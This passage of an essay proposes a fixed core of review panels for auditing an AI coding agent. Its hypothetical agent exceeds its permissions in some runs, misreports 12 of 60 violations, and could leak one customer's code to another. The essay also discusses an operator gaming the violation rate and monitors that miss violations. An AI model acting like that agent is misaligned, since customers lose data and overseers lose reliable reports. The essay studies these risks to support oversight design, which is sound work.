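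His historical example is the adaptive menus Microsoft introduced in Office 2000, after the press complained that Office was "bloated". Each menu opened as a short list of the most popular commands and expanded to the full list after a few seconds, or when the user clicked an arrow at the bottom. The short list gained commands that the user chose often and dropped ones they never used.

Microsoft's *Combating the Perception of Bloat (Why the UI, Part 3)* explains why this failed. People used such different commands that no default short menu suited everyone. Anyone who couldn't find a command had to read the menu twice, because the extra commands appeared in between the ones they had already read. The program's predictions were also often wrong, so a command could be in one place today and gone two days later. The post concludes that automatic customisation is usually worse than none unless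 it works perfectly.

In January 2006, Microsoft turned personalized menus off by default in future versions, though users could still turn them on (*The End of Personalized Menus*, 2006). One reader welcomed the change because technical support helpers would say "It's the 7th item from the top of the menu" to callers who could see only six. The engineering manager's colleagues had the same trouble with his "spike in week one".

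The posts give one company's reasons for dropping its own feature and contain no measurements. A current model can probably guess what a reviewer wants much better than Office 2000 could. But a wrong guess in Office delayed users by a few seconds, and they could always open the full menu with one click. A reviewer whose view leaves out the false reports may have no full list to open and no reason to look for one.

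### Keeping some things in place

Bernstein's argument is strongest for a reviewer exploring the record, and the sceptics' for reviewers who have to discuss what they found. A screen could support both activities by keeping a core fixed and generating the rest.

Some evidence suggests that people want part of a generated screen to stay the same. *Maru* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that remembers how a user has grouped, ranked and named things, such as apartments sorted by neighbourhood, and keeps this structure whenever it generates a new screen. In a study with 12 people, approval of the screens fell from 74% to 61% as sessions went on with this memory, and from 71% to 33% without it. But each person kept their own structure, so the study doesn't show that a group would benefit from sharing one.

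A fixed core could also help because generated screens look finished. In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) showed ten people generated pages and asked what they would change. The participants suggested 332 changes, but often said the polished look had kept them from considering any. One said that once he had seen a design, "nothing better comes to mind". These were opinions about design, but a reviewer may be just as slow to wonder which facts a polished page lacks. If the core always includes those facts, the reviewer doesn't have to think of them.

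### Four ways to fix part of the screen

#### Certified queries

An organisation can fix how everyone calculates a number. In Claude Data (called Claude Dashboards until November 10, 2026), a company's data team can certify the queries that everyone should use, according to Anthropic's *Claude Whiteboards, Claude Sheets, and Claude Data* (2026). The feature, still in beta, puts a "certified" badge on charts built on those queries. A data team could use it to define a violation as a run with at least one forbidden action, so that no reviewer's tool would count edits instead.

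*How Anthropic enables self-service data analytics with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company's staff use such definitions. When someone asks a question, Claude first looks for an approved metric. If one fits, it calls a function that gives the same number everywhere in the company. Otherwise it turns to curated notes about the data, and then to raw tables. A footer on each answer shows which of these it used, how fresh the data is and who is responsible for it. Anthropic also tried having a model write the definitions from raw tables and old queries. The results looked plausible but repeated the ambiguities they were supposed to remove, and a smaller set curated by people worked better.

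The badge covers how a metric is calculated but not the choice of metric. "Violations per week" could easily be certified, and the badge would then make the engineering manager's falling line more convincing.

It makes more sense to require certified queries in the core and allow uncertified ones elsewhere with a clear label than to block every uncertified query. A full ban would prevent many wrong numbers, but people can certify queries only for questions they have already thought of. Nobody on the panel had thought to count false reports, so a ban could have stopped a curious reviewer from finding them.

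#### Approved components

A catalogue of components, as in Google's A2UI, limits what the model can put on the screen. *shinygenui* (Xiao, 2026) describes a small version for Shiny, a toolkit for building web apps in R. Before drawing a component, the program also checks the settings the model has chosen for it. If a setting names a column that isn't in the data, the program rejects the request and returns an error message so the model can try again. Once a chart is on the screen, its sliders work without the model.

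The engineering manager's chart would have passed this check, because "week" and "violations" are real columns. Lee and colleagues add that approved components can still form a screen that clashes with the rest of the application, and that a strict catalogue may rule out a custom component that would have been fine.

#### Mandatory panels

A mandatory panel appears on every reviewer's screen, whatever they asked. The application should build it from a fixed query, without going through the model, because the model's assurance that it included the required facts may be wrong. *Design Theater* (2026) reports that interface-generating tools frequently give reasons for their designs that don't match the interfaces they produce.

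If reviewers know that everyone has the same panels, each can mention the 30% without explaining where it came from. But people can skip a panel they see every week. The generated part of the page can also undermine the panel, for instance with a caption that attributes the 30% to the customer's unusual setup.

#### Shared links

The simplest method is a link that opens one reviewer's view on a colleague's screen. It lets the auditor look at the "spike" in a few seconds, but it may not show him what the reviewer saw. A hands-on test in *Claude Dashboards and Live Artifacts*, by tl;dv, which sells its own dashboards, found that what a viewer sees depends on how the dashboard gets its data. The tester's dashboard had saved the data in files. One that fetches live data could show a colleague newer numbers, or only the data he has permission to read.

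According to the test, other material in the chat, such as project instructions or the memory of past chats, can also shape a dashboard. A colleague who opens the link sees the dashboard but not the material that shaped it. A link also helps only if its owner thinks the view is worth sharing, and the account manager might not realise that her 30% is.

### What belongs in the core

A core that included everything would be as unreadable as the log. A sensible test for including a fact is whether any realistic value of it would lead at least one reviewer to vote differently, if everything else the reviewers know stayed the same. The test has to use possible values because the organisation should choose the panels before it knows the numbers, so that nobody can drop a panel because of what it shows.

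The programming language of the agent's code would fail the test. So would the weekly number of violations, because a drop from 24 to 6 could mean a better agent or simply fewer runs. The weekly rate passes. For the coding agent, the test gives six panels:

| Panel | What it shows here | What could change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Overall rate | 60 of 2,000 runs (3%) | A rate far above the organisation's limit |
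| 2. Rate by customer, highest first | 45 of 150 runs (30%) at one customer, 15 of 1,850 (0.8%) elsewhere | One customer with a much higher rate |
| 3. Weekly rate, with number of runs | 3% every week, while runs fell from 800 to 200 | A steady rise |
| 4. Agent's reports compared with its actions | 12 of 60 violations misreported | False reports, if a safeguard relies on the reports |
| 5. Most serious violation | A link to the run | One act that nobody can undo |
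| 6. Coverage and detection | Runs 1 to 2,000, and the share of planted violations that the monitor caught | Missing runs, or a monitor that misses many violations |

The third panel should also split the weekly rates by customer, in case the mix of customers changes.

The sixth panel is easy to forget. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with four practitioners who evaluate AI systems at work. They wanted to know how much of a system an audit had covered, whether they could reproduce its findings, and how well the AI agents that helped with the audit had performed. In the three-reviewer case, if the monitor catches only half of all violations, the true rate is about 6%, and every other panel makes the system look better than it is.

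Access rules can make it hard to give every reviewer a common core. The account manager is allowed to read only her own customer's runs, so her second panel has to combine all other customers' runs into one row. If she isn't allowed to see even the combined figure, she should vote only on whether the agent can keep working for her customer.

The test also misses facts that matter only in combination. No organisation can list every such combination in advance, so reviewers need to be able to add facts from their own views to the core.

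### An order of work

The core's timing matters as well as its content. A review could go through five steps:

1. Each reviewer explores the record privately, using any generated views they like.
2. Each writes down a first judgment and the facts behind it.
3. All of them open the common view, which contains the core panels and the facts from step 2.
4. They discuss the case.
5. They record the decision and their reasons, along with the saved views.

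Park and colleagues' results support using AI freely to search for problems and sparingly to judge them. They had 71 people try to make AI shopping assistants misbehave, with and without help from AI agents. The help raised the share of successful attacks from 4.0% to 14.2% and led people to try a wider range of attacks, although the agents' suggestions sometimes narrowed what people tried next. But people often accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with little change. Reviewers should therefore write their first judgment themselves, in private, so that one person's mistake doesn't spread to the others.

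Reviewers see the common view before the discussion so that everyone means the same thing by "the rate". They write down the decision last so that nobody has to reconstruct it from memory.

A review tool should clearly mark when the reviewer moves from one step to the next. *Elemental Alchemist* (2026), a study of a tool for designing visual effects, suggests that an explicit transition from exploring to committing may matter as much as the ability to generate things. For example, a button could lock the reviewer's first judgment and open the common view.

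It is debatable whether the core should wait until step 3. If the six panels are on every screen from the start, all three reviewers will probably begin with the same six questions, and a mistake in a panel will affect all their first judgments. But if the panels first appear at step 3, the engineering manager might dismiss the flat 3% because he has already written that violations were falling. Asking for an estimate instead of a vote may help him change his mind.

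For an experienced panel, the delay seems worth the risk. A reviewer working alone has no colleagues whose independence needs protecting, so the core should come first. If the agent is damaging files at the time, somebody should stop it first and review it afterwards.

### When the core is out of date or somebody games it

Suppose the agent becomes able to send emails in week 5, but the query behind the panels checks only for forbidden file changes. The agent could email one customer's code to another customer, and the panels would show no violation.

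Definitions can go out of date quickly. Anthropic saw the accuracy of its data system fall from about 95% to about 65% in a month because the notes Claude relied on were not updated as the data changed. The company then moved the notes next to the code that defines the data, so that one change could update both. An automatic check now flags changes that don't update the notes. An organisation could likewise withhold new tools from the agent until somebody updates the definition of a violation. Each panel should also show who owns it and when that person last checked it.

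The organisation shouldn't keep adding panels without removing any. Kim and colleagues found that Maru's screens suited people less well when old rules piled up or the user moved on to a different part of the task. A panel that has shown zero for a year may still be useful, like a smoke alarm that has never gone off, so the organisation should remove a panel only if no value it could realistically show would change the decision.

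With a fixed core, the operator also knows which numbers to improve. The operator could cut the overall violation rate from 3% to 1.5% by having the agent make 2,000 trivial extra runs, without preventing any violations. Private exploration is a useful defence because an operator who knows the six panels still can't predict what else three reviewers will ask. An outside auditor could also add one unannounced panel to each review.

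### The same facts in different forms

A fixed core that had to look identical on every screen would exclude some reviewers. A blind reviewer can't use a line chart, and one with a cognitive disability may need shorter sentences and fewer items at a time.

*LLM-Driven Accessible Interface* (Jerry, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adapts a page to a person's needs. It starts from templates that meet WCAG 2.2, the international guidelines for accessible web content, and the European standard EN 301 549. Rules match each need in the person's profile to a change, such as plain language or pictograms for someone who needs cognitive support, and a language model makes the change. Before the page appears, automatic checks test whether the text is readable, keeps its meaning and agrees with the facts. Text that fails goes back to the model or to a person. Supervisors can inspect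 the logs later and correct the rules.

The researchers demonstrated the system with medication instructions for a patient with a mild cognitive disability and a hearing impairment. They haven't yet fully evaluated it with users, so the design is promising but unproven. *Automating the Application of HCI Principles* (2026) predicts that every user will get accessibility by default, though it notes that generated interfaces are notoriously hard to verify.

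Separate versions can also leave some reviewers with a worse one. For example, a simplified page might say that the agent "sometimes" broke the rules at one customer, which would give its reader less information to support an argument than everyone else has.

The core can avoid this by storing its content separately from its presentation. The second panel's content is four counts: 45 violations in 150 runs, and 15 in 1,850. One reviewer could get these as a table, another as a large-print bar chart, and a third as speech: "At one customer, the agent exceeded its permissions in 45 of 150 runs." A plain-language version could add "3 in every 10 runs", as long as it kept the counts. A program can easily check that every version includes all four numbers. It can't judge tone as reliably, but with only six panels, people can write the wording for each version in advance and have software fill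 in only the numbers.

All versions should keep the same panel numbers and order, so that "the first row of panel 2" refers to the same row whether a reviewer is listening or looking. Any reviewer should also be able to open any version. The account manager may prefer the plain one for reasons unrelated to disability, and a reviewer who suspects a version is missing something can check it against the others.

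Experts have the opposite complaint, that they lose time on panels meant for other people. The core test partly addresses this by excluding facts that couldn't change the decision. But someone who reviews 40 agents, with six panels for each and a minute per panel, would still need four hours. For routine reviews, the tool could shrink a panel to one line when its value hasn't changed and is within a limit the organisation set beforehand. It should never remove a panel on the grounds that an expert usually ignores it.
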